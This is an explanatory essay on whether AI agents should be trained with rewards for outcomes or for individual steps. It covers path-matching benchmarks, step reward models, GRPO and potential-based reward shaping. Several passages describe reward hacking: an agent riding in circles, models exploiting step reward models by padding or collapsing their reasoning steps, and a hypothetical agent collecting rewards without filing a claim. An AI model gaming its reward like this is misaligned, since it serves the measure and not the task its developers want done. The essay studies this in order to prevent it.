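If all six premises hold for a task, the developer should reward the outcome and not the steps. The first three are reasons to avoid step rewards, but they don't show that outcome rewards work. The premises also hold better for some tasks than others, so the argument can be strong for office work and weak for another kind of task.

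### Many routes to the same result

The simplest way to judge steps is to compare them with a recording of somebody doing the task. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Paid workers carried out the tasks in a browser while a tool recorded their actions, an average of 7.3 per task. The model is given a saved copy of each page and the recorded actions so far, and must predict the next action. A step is right only if the model picks an accepted element of the page and does the right thing with it, and a task succeeds only if every step is right. On new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of tasks.

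Path matching is safe and takes few resources, because no agent uses a live website. But Deng and colleagues acknowledged that it can produce false failures. An agent fails immediately if it takes an action that the saved pages don't cover, even when that action would have led to the right result.

Suppose someone records the travel claim on a day when the server works. With the claim form already open, the recording has six actions before submission: finding the receipts, reading the policy, entering the amount, entering the cost code, attaching the train receipt and attaching the hotel receipt. An agent that reads the policy before looking for the receipts fails at its first step, even though it goes on to file an identical claim. The agent only needs to find the receipts before entering the amount or attaching anything, and to read the policy before entering the code. Path matching accepts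 only one of the 90 orders that meet these constraints.

Path matching would also fail the ten-step episode from earlier. The agent listed the open claims and deleted a duplicate, which the person in the recording had no reason to do because their server hadn't timed out. The agent would lose marks for the two steps that corrected the result.

*ScribeAgent* (2024) found that many of its agent's errors on Mind2Web were harmless. For example, the agent chose a different element with the same function, or clicked on a text box before typing when the recording went straight to typing. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants black shoes in size 10 and can set the color and size filters in either order. Its scoring accepts such swaps, which helps when the agent reorders recorded actions but not when it finds a route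 that nobody recorded.

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) shows how large the error can be. It scored agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks by path matching, and then let them loose on the live websites while a person judged whether they had succeeded:

| Agent | Every step matches | At most one mismatch | Success on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on the recordings | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
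| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V, choosing from a list of elements | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person locating the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The GPT-4V agent that chose from a list succeeded on 34 tasks, but path matching would have rewarded it for only three. Path matching also ranks FLAN-T5-XL above that agent, presumably because FLAN-T5-XL had learned to predict the annotators' habits, even though it does far worse on the live sites. Allowing one mismatch makes the comparison even more misleading.

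Alternative routes probably explain only part of the gap. On a live site, an agent can also notice and correct a mistake, and the researchers had to replace some tasks because the websites had changed. But an agent that corrects a mistake has still done the task, so its ability to recover is another reason to prefer the live result.

Scoring by result avoids most of these false fails. *WebArena* (2023) compares an agent's written answer with a reference, requiring an exact match, a reply that contains the reference, or GPT-4's judgement that the two agree. It also includes impossible requests, such as finding a shop's telephone number when the site doesn't give one. Path matching would work badly for these requests, since an agent can look in many different places before concluding that the number isn't there. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), WebArena's successor, WebChoreArena, also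 scores by result.

*WebAgent-R1* (2025) evaluates agents only on whether they reach the goal, because several trajectories may complete a web task. However, one of its rules compares the address of the final page with a reference address. An agent that reaches the right information on a different page would fail this check, so the rule brings back a little of the path matching it was meant to avoid.

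Sometimes a particular action is necessary. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a set of 300 web tasks with partial credit, has a sample rubric in which one criterion is that the agent viewed a project's chat history, which is reasonable if the work depends on the messages. Another criterion is that the agent typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file. This is harder to defend, because an agent could upload a file that already had the right name. A checker could look at the file's name instead.

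Because an agent can take many routes to the same outcome, a fixed path is a bad standard, but this doesn't rule out step rewards. A competent judge could assess each step on its merits and approve any sensible route. Whether this is practical depends on how much the judgements cost and how good they are.

### What it costs to judge a step

The early evidence comes from mathematics, where a step is a line of written reasoning rather than an action with a tool. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school problems with whole-number answers. They trained some models using only the final answers. Each such model wrote 96 solutions per problem and was trained further on the ones that ended in the right number. They trained other models to imitate complete solutions written by people.

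The researchers also trained reward models, which are language models that score solutions. An outcome reward model learns from labels for the final answer, and a step reward model learns from human labels for each line. Either can choose the best of 96 solutions to a test problem or supply the reward for more training. People then checked solutions with correct answers for mistakes in the reasoning:

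| Training | How the final solution is chosen | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
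| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many correct answers as training on human solutions, and it needed one to four tokens of labels per problem instead of hundreds. But more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that there are "2 days in a day", but still multiplied correctly and got 12.

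Even these short solutions were hard to judge consistently. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each one. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of the annotations because an annotator disagreed with the others too often or a problem was ambiguous, leaving 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For the model in the first row of the table, the rate of flawed reasoning is 7.9% if two raters must both find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. Solutions in the training data averaged about six steps of school arithmetic, and people are unlikely to agree more about step 139 of a reimbursement claim.

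The outcome reward model was a fairly good judge of steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. The link between good steps and a good outcome is looser in the travel claim, where the agent created a duplicate and still succeeded.

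Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much clearer advantage for step labels. Working at OpenAI with GPT-4 and harder competition problems, they collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test. The resulting step reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among many solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step reward model was correct on 72.9%, the outcome reward model on 63.8% and a majority vote on 61.3%.

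The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a smaller scale. They used the large step reward model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. They attribute this to credit assignment, because step labels show where a wrong solution has a mistake, while an outcome label shows only that it has one. Nearly every solution to a hard problem has a mistake, so the outcome label adds very little information.

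This is a serious objection to outcome rewards. Step labels improved the final answers as well as the reasoning, and knowing where an attempt went wrong should help even more in an episode of 300 steps. Lightman and colleagues also explain that the earlier study found almost no difference because a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage appears with more step labels.

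But they only used the reward models to choose among finished solutions. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model is trained for thousands of updates to get high scores from a step reward model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did try step reward models for large-scale training and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

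- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A model trained against a learned step reward model ends up exploiting its mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes extra computing power and complicates everything else.

The company's R1-Zero model learned from rewards set by simple rules instead. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and for code, it ran tests. A second rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which shows that a model can learn long chains of reasoning without step labels.

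Not all of DeepSeek's reasons apply to agents. Defining a step is rarely difficult for an agent, because each action and the response to it form a natural unit. But judging whether the step was right is harder, because its value may depend on records the agent hasn't seen or on what it does 200 steps later.

The third reason concerns learned judges, whether they score steps or outcomes. DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks because they were open to reward hacking. A model that grades a finished report has this weakness, but a program that checks a step, such as whether a claim now has code 4420, does not. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking, but attributes this to their reliance on a known correct answer, so the advantage would shrink for work that has no such answer.

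DeepSeek also says that step reward models are good at ranking a handful of finished responses, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them, so the two results are compatible. Uesato and colleagues did train against reward models, with good results, but for no more than five rounds. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 updates, which gives a model far more opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors.

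Judging every step of a long agent task takes a lot of time. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to look at a screenshot and judge the action, a 300-step trajectory would take two and a half hours to label, longer than the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs to do the median *OSWorld 2.0* task. R1-Zero learned from 512 responses per update, or about 5.3 million in total, and nobody could label that many trajectories by hand. People would have to label a sample, train a reward model to judge the rest, and label more as the agent's behavior moved away from the sample.

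*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls human step labeling prohibitively expensive and discusses an automatic alternative, in which a program explores a tree of possible continuations. In a simple version, the harness saves the state of the environment after each step and lets the agent continue from there several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point. If the share falls from 60% to 20% after a step, the step was probably a mistake.

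Labeling a 300-step trajectory by running eight continuations from each step takes 2,400 partial runs. If every continuation ends at step 300, these runs contain about 359,000 steps, nearly 1,200 times as many as the trajectory itself.

Eight continuations are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true chance of success is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 25 points. Most steps change the chance of success by much less than that. Reducing the error in the difference to five points would take 200 continuations per step. And if the agent succeeds only 5% of the time from some point, all eight continuations will fail about two times in three, which makes a difficult but promising position look hopeless.

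A developer can reduce the number of partial runs by labeling fewer points. Testing every twentieth step takes 120 partial runs instead of 2,400, but each label then applies to a block of 20 steps. The harness must still be able to restore the environment to each saved state, which is routine for a software container but usually impossible for a live claims system. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models* also points out that limiting the height and width of the search tree makes the data less diverse.

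Judging a step usually takes a lot of work, and is often unreliable, when it requires a person's opinion or an estimate of the future. It takes little work when a program can test something definite about the current state. Many long tasks contain both kinds of step, and developers now train some agents with step rewards. Even accurate step rewards can cause trouble, because the agent will try to collect as many of them as it can.

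### Riding in circles

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding results rather than methods, and give chess as an example. A program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

In a 1998 bicycle simulation by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent had to learn to balance and ride to a goal. It got a small reward for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it could earn the reward on every approach and lose nothing on the way back.

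The same thing could happen with the travel claim. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct claim and 0.1 each time it opens the travel policy before entering a code. Opening the policy is a good habit, and an accurate judge would approve of it. But ten unnecessary visits would earn as much as the claim, and an agent allowed 300 steps could earn 30 without filing anything.

Language models have exploited rewards in similar ways. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained models on mathematics with rewards from a step reward model. When the training summed these rewards, the models wrote more and more steps of thinking and fewer steps that solved the problem. Another reward calculation penalized responses with more steps, and the model eventually put its whole response into one step, so there were no separate steps to judge. Another run, with doubled step rewards, collapsed after 365 updates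 even though the model was also rewarded for correct answers. The paper proposes scoring a line of reasoning by its worst step instead of the sum, so that extra steps can't raise the score.

Developers sometimes accept slightly worse performance to get steps they prefer. DeepSeek's R1 model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. The model performed slightly worse, but people found its reasoning easier to read. A step reward like this is sensible if the developer cares about the steps themselves. The risk comes from step rewards that are meant to help the agent reach a result but instead lead it away from that result.

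There is a way to reward progress without creating this competition. Write $\Phi(s)$ for a number that measures how promising state $s$ is, called its potential. After each step, the agent gets an extra reward equal to the change in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this reward never changes which behavior is best, for any environment, original reward and choice of $\Phi$. If episodes end, the potential after the last step must count as zero. They also proved that for any extra reward without this form, there is an environment where adding it makes the originally best behavior worse than another.

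The first result is easy to check when $\gamma = 1$, as in the plain sum of rewards used earlier. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_T)\big) = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. Since $\Phi(s_{T+1}) = 0$, the new return is

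$$G' = G - \Phi(s_1).$$

Every attempt at the task starts from the same state, so every return changes by the same amount and the best behavior doesn't change. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal. Riding ten meters closer would add 10 to the return and riding ten meters back would subtract 10, so riding in a circle would add nothing.

For the travel claim, let the potential be 0.2 for each of the five conditions that currently holds. At the start only one holds, which is that nothing else in the system has changed. The ten-step episode then goes like this:

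| Step | What happens | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The agent reads the e-mails and the policy, and claim 118 opens unseen | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | Claim 119 opens, so there is now a duplicate | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | The agent enters the amount and the code | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 6 | It attaches the right receipts | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 7 | It lists the open claims | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | It deletes claim 118 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
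| 9 | It submits the claim and notifies the approver | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| 10 | The episode ends | 0 | −1.0 |

The extra rewards add up to −0.2, so with the reward of 1 for a correct claim, the return is 0.8. If the agent had left the duplicate in place, the extra rewards would be the same and the return would be −0.2. The successful attempt returns 1 more than the failed one, as it would without the extra rewards. Reopening the policy earns no extra reward because it doesn't change the potential.

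Without the large deduction at the end, the agent would keep up to 1 point for the conditions it had met, on top of the reward for a correct claim. Suppose one plan has a 30% chance of meeting all five conditions and otherwise meets none, while another always meets four. If only correct claims are rewarded, the first plan is worth 0.3 and the second is worth 0. If the agent also keeps its final potential, the first plan is worth $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ and the second is worth 0.8, leaving aside the constant for the starting state, so the agent would prefer the plan that never files a correct claim.

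The theorem is of limited use in practice because it applies only to the best possible behavior. Real training stops well before that, so a poor choice of potential can still slow learning. The benefit also depends on the training method. DeepSeek's method compares the total reward of each response with the average for other responses to the same question. If an agent were trained this way, using only episode totals, subtracting 0.2 from every total would make no difference. The extra rewards can help only a method that uses them individually to work out which steps were good.

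The developer also needs a measure of progress. For the travel claim, a program can count the conditions met after every step. The Astropy bug has no such measure, because its two failing tests keep failing until the agent changes the right line. A potential based on passing tests would stay flat while the agent searches and reads, which is when guidance would be most useful.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a more general condition for step rewards to be safe. Let $h$ be everything the agent has seen and done so far. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{step},t}^*(h)$ be the actions that can lead to the highest total of future step rewards, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out},t}^*(h)$ the actions that can lead to the best expected outcome. Behavior that is best for the step rewards is always best for the outcome if and only if

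$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{step},t}^*(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out},t}^*(h) \quad \text{for every } h.$$

Whatever has happened so far, the step rewards must never make a worse action look best or tie for best. This condition applies to the total of future rewards, so a single step can have a misleading score if later rewards make up for it. Potential-based rewards satisfy the condition, but other rewards can too. For example, rewarding an agent only the first time it opens the policy would probably be harmless in a task where every good plan involves reading the policy anyway.

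Wu and colleagues warn in particular about scores that depend only on the latest result. In the travel claim, such a score might reward attaching the £41 restaurant bill, which is a genuine receipt. Only an earlier e-mail shows that the meal was on the weekend after the trip.

The researchers tested the idea in an artificial task in which an agent pays for evidence from unreliable tools and then guesses a hidden target. Models trained on outcome rewards and models trained on step rewards learned different ways of deciding when to buy more evidence. As the researchers brought the step rewards closer to the condition, the models' decisions moved closer to the best ones. The difference also appeared in a pretrained language model that used tools described in ordinary language.

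The researchers could test the condition because a program can calculate the best action in their task exactly. Nobody can do this for a real claims system, and a developer who could would have little need to train the agent by trial and error. Potential-based rewards have an advantage in such a task because they are safe by construction, as long as there is some progress to measure.

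## How an agent learns from one reward at the end

The finished repair is almost the only thing a developer can reward in the Astropy bug, and many long tasks are like it. The fourth premise of the argument is that a reward for the result is enough to learn from. One number after 300 steps can't show which steps mattered, but training uses many attempts, and over enough of them the steps that help turn up more often in the successes.

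### From a score to a change in the model

Training should move the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. In most machine learning, a program finds this direction by tracing how each weight affects the result. Here the result also depends on a claims system or a compiler, which the program can't trace through. The policy gradient avoids this problem. Williams published the basic version, REINFORCE, in 1992.

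Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that the agent produces trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ for the final reward. The expected return is the sum over all possible trajectories:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) is $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$. Nobody can add up every possible trajectory. But calculus gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the sum into an average:

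$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

A trainer can estimate an average by running the agent a number of times. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's responses don't depend on $\theta$, so their terms vanish:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

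Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ given everything it has seen and done so far. The trainer runs the agent, looks at the final reward, and makes every action in the attempt more likely in proportion to that reward. This doesn't require anyone to know how the claims system works internally.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula only increases the probability of successful attempts. Trainers therefore usually subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, giving $R - b$, so that attempts scoring below the baseline become less likely. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all trajectories always add to 1, but a good one makes the estimate less noisy.

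The more a step raises the chance of success, the fewer attempts it takes to detect its effect. Suppose that listing the open claims raises the chance from 40% to 60%. With about 50 attempts that include the step and 50 that don't, the difference would be twice its standard error. If another step raises the chance only from 49.5% to 50.5%, it takes about 20,000 of each. A 300-step task probably has a few steps with effects as large as the first and many more with effects as small as the second.

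### Comparing attempts at the same task

The trainer still needs a baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward, which is expensive when the first model is already very large. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, runs the agent several times on the same task and uses the group's average score instead. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

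$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the travel claim and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

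*VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. If the ten-step episode from earlier is one of the two successes, all ten steps get +1.73, including the retry that created the duplicate. In another attempt, the agent might read the policy, enter the right code and attach the right receipts, but leave a duplicate behind, so every step gets −0.58. Good steps can be separated from bad ones only by comparing attempts across many groups, unless the trainer uses a method that gives steps different credit, as described in the next section.

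Attempts are expensive, so a trainer often makes several updates from one batch, and GRPO limits how far they can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. The trainer maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a successful attempt that had a probability of 10% brings no further gain once it reaches 12%. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. Both limits help to stop a lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

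### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, however close some of the attempts came. For an agent with a 2% success rate, the chance of this is $0.98^8 \approx 85\%$. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with both successes and failures | Most information in one result |
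|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.02 bits |
| 2% | 14.9% | 0.14 bits |
| 10% | 57.0% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 99.2% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 57.0% | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 14.9% | 0.14 bits |

The middle column optimistically assumes that every task has the same success rate. In practice, repeated runs of one model on one task usually all succeed or all fail, so a trainer who ignored difficulty when picking tasks would probably get no signal from most groups, even if the average success rate looked good.

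Partial credit helps because eight failures with different scores still produce a signal. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among eight attempts would get. When a judge model does the scoring, a difference of 0.01 may well be noise.

The right-hand column comes from information theory. One bit is what a yes-or-no answer gives you when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$ carries at most

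$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, a formula that *bits per sample* uses to compare reinforcement learning with ordinary training on text. At 2%, this is only 0.14, since one more failure is no surprise. Nor does the result show where an attempt went wrong. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that attempts with completely different mistakes can receive the same reward.

A single pass/fail reward gives at most one bit of information, however long the episode is. Toby Ord guesses in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that OpenAI's o3 produced about a million tokens per attempt on tasks it completed half the time. Training on such tasks would give at most one bit per million tokens, and a seventh of that at a 2% success rate. A model learning to predict text can get about three bits from each token.

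### Why so little information can be enough

R1-Zero learned from at most 5.3 million bits (about two thirds of a megabyte), one for each attempt, and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose fivefold. If the number of bits were all that mattered, outcome training should hardly work.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, suggests that a model can learn from such rewards with only a small change. The researchers froze a model with eight billion weights and trained only an add-on with about three million. They rewarded correct answers to about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. Each attempt's reward supplied at most one bit, so the add-on had to absorb no more than 320,000 bits. The model learned as well as when all its weights were trained. When they trained models to imitate large collections of text, small add-ons ran out of capacity.

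*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, suggests that outcome rewards work despite supplying few bits because every bit is relevant to finishing the task. Predicting text supplies far more bits, but most of them are irrelevant to any given task. The essay's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation gives a signal on every token and should work much better if only the number of bits mattered.

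Ord had already conceded that the value of information depends on its subject, and that his figures are upper limits, not measurements, so the two mostly agree. A few bits of information can make a large difference when the model can almost do the task already. An outcome reward can teach an agent to check for duplicate claims if the agent already does so sometimes, but it couldn't realistically teach the agent to read.

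### Getting the first successes

An agent has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from a reward at the end, so much of the practical work goes into getting those first successes. Usually the model first trains by imitation, learning to predict the next action at each point in recordings of successful attempts by people or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then starts from a success rate well above zero.

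*bits per sample* recommends making tasks harder as the model improves, so that the success rate stays in a useful range. Self-play does this automatically in board games, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time. A trainer can also discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, since they provide no learning signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores only samples with a nonzero advantage and updates the model once it has a full batch. This keeps the discarded groups from diluting the update, but the trainer still has to generate them. At a 2% success rate, it takes about 54 attempts on average to get one group of eight that contains both successes and failures.

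Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one success. With 64 attempts per task and a 2% success rate, only 27% of groups would contain none. But if each attempt takes 12 hours, one group uses 768 machine-hours, and at a 0.1% success rate, about 94% of groups would still contain no successes.

For very long tasks, a trainer can raise the time limit in stages, as Liu and colleagues did for paper reproduction, so that early attempts use less compute and involve fewer decisions. This works much better with partial credit than with a binary score, since an attempt limited to two hours will rarely meet every requirement of a 12-hour task.

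Step rewards can also help an agent find successes without becoming its goal. In *RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the agent trains briefly on step rewards and then makes some attempts. The trainer scores these attempts by their final result alone and mixes them into the main agent's training, where they make up an eighth of each batch. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, this raised the success rate over plain GRPO by 5.7 percentage points on household tasks and 5.5 on simulated shopping. If the step rewards are misleading, the copy may waste its attempts, but the main agent still learns only from final results.

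### What agents trained on results have achieved

The clearest gains come from small models on fairly short tasks. In *TAPO*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with plain GRPO as a baseline for their own method. The agents had to buy a product matching a description in WebShop, a simulated store, or do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based world. *WebAgent-R1* used success or failure as the reward on a smaller version of WebArena, after a first stage of imitation. The test on very long tasks is KLong, an agent that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce research papers.

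| Task | Model | Final reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | Success or failure | 7.8% | 66.1% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Success or failure | 14.8% | 77.6% |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B | Success or failure | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| PaperBench | KLong, 106 billion weights | Judge model's rubric score | 55.9 | 62.6 |

The last two gains aren't directly comparable, because KLong's "before" score was measured after its imitation stage, while WebArena-Lite's was measured before any training.

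In *TAPO*, even a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.1% to 72.8% on ALFWorld, while GPT-4o scored 48.0% without special training. The comparison favors the small model because it had practiced on the same kind of task, but its improvement shows that an agent can learn a multi-step skill from the final result alone. The starting success rate also matters. If every WebShop task were equally hard, an agent with a 7.8% success rate would have at least one success in 48% of its groups of eight attempts.

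KLong shows how much harder it is to learn from one reward at the end when an attempt takes hours. Imitation raised its PaperBench score by 17.3 points, and reinforcement learning added only 6.7. The score was 57.3 with a two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six. Liu and colleagues had to split each attempt into overlapping pieces to fit the model's context window, and they assigned a reward to each piece. They subtracted the group's average from each reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences between scores stayed small.

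KLong's reward is a graded rubric score for the finished code. For training, Liu and colleagues used a different judge from the benchmark's official one, partly to avoid tailoring KLong to the official judge. The training setup, with rubrics written by another agent, gave higher scores than the official judge with human-written rubrics (60.7 versus 52.3 for GPT-5), but both ranked the same three models in the same order. KLong is therefore good evidence that a graded final score can improve an agent on very long tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether a pass-or-fail score could.

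The training carried over only slightly to other work. After reinforcement learning, KLong solved 314 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and 8 of 48 hard terminal tasks, up from 7. Either difference could easily be chance. It also solved 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15, which is a bit more convincing. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, and these results fit that view, though they come from a single model.

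An agent's score can also rise while one of its skills doesn't improve. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studied agents that had to ask questions before giving a final answer, including in medical cases. Training on final rewards raised their scores, but they didn't gather more information. The agents were poor at using the answers they received, so good questions rarely led to better results and training did little to reinforce them. When a stronger model or hand-written rules interpreted the same answers, good questions were much more closely linked to success.

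The same thing could happen in a claims task. Suppose an agent finds the employee number in an old report half the time, but enters it correctly only 10% of the times it finds it, so it gets the number right in 5% of attempts. Learning to find the number every time would raise this to 10%, which is a weak signal for a large improvement in searching. If the agent always entered the number correctly, the same improvement would raise success from 50% to 100%.

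### How much harder is it in theory?

Learning from the final result alone can be very slow. Finding the combination to a lock with ten dials of ten digits could take ten billion tries if the only feedback is whether the lock opens. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 tries are enough.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for simplified language models. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the original model gives the correct response. If $\alpha$ isn't tiny, a policy-gradient method can make the correct response almost certain in a number of attempts that grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. But if the model does little better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. A reward after every token removes this exponential growth. In their experiments, the probability of responses that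 started near zero stayed near zero under outcome rewards but rose under step rewards.

The model assumes that each prompt has one correct response and that every token can be checked perfectly. Agent tasks usually allow many routes to a correct result, such as a correct travel claim, and perfect step checks are rare. The dependence on $\alpha$ probably still holds, and it matches what happens in practice. It also explains why imitation is so useful, since imitation raises $\alpha$ before the compute-heavy reinforcement learning begins.

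There is a more hopeful result too. If you have enough shopping receipts that show only the totals, and the purchases vary, you can work out the price of each item. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this for training on a fixed set of recorded attempts. They fit a step reward to each action so that the sum over an attempt matches its final reward, and then train on the fitted rewards. The resulting error is at most proportional to

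$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

leaving out a logarithmic term, where $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of attempts. $C$ measures coverage: it is small if the recordings often include the situations and actions that a better agent would meet. Learning from results is then harder than learning from steps only by a polynomial factor, not an exponential one.

A polynomial factor can still be large. To keep the same guarantee when a task grows from 10 steps to 300, a trainer would need $30^3 = 27{,}000$ times as many attempts if nothing else changed. This is an upper bound, so the number actually needed may be far lower. But coverage is also likely to worsen as tasks get longer, because the recordings are less likely to include what a much better agent would do.

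Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to agents that gather their own experience. With good coverage, outcome rewards are again almost as good as step rewards. They also construct a two-step problem where the difference is exponential. If the reward depends on $d$ features, the number of episodes an agent needs grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards, but is at least $e^{cd}$, for some constant $c$, if the agent sees only the total reward. A short task can therefore be harder to learn from outcome rewards than a long one, depending on how the reward is built and what the agent can explore.

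*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a smaller gap for training a model to verify chains of reasoning. With $n$ steps, learning from final results takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100, and the same formula gives about 53 for 300 steps. At 300 steps, outcome labels would still be cheaper if step labels cost more than 53 times as much as a final check, which seems plausible when people have to label the steps.

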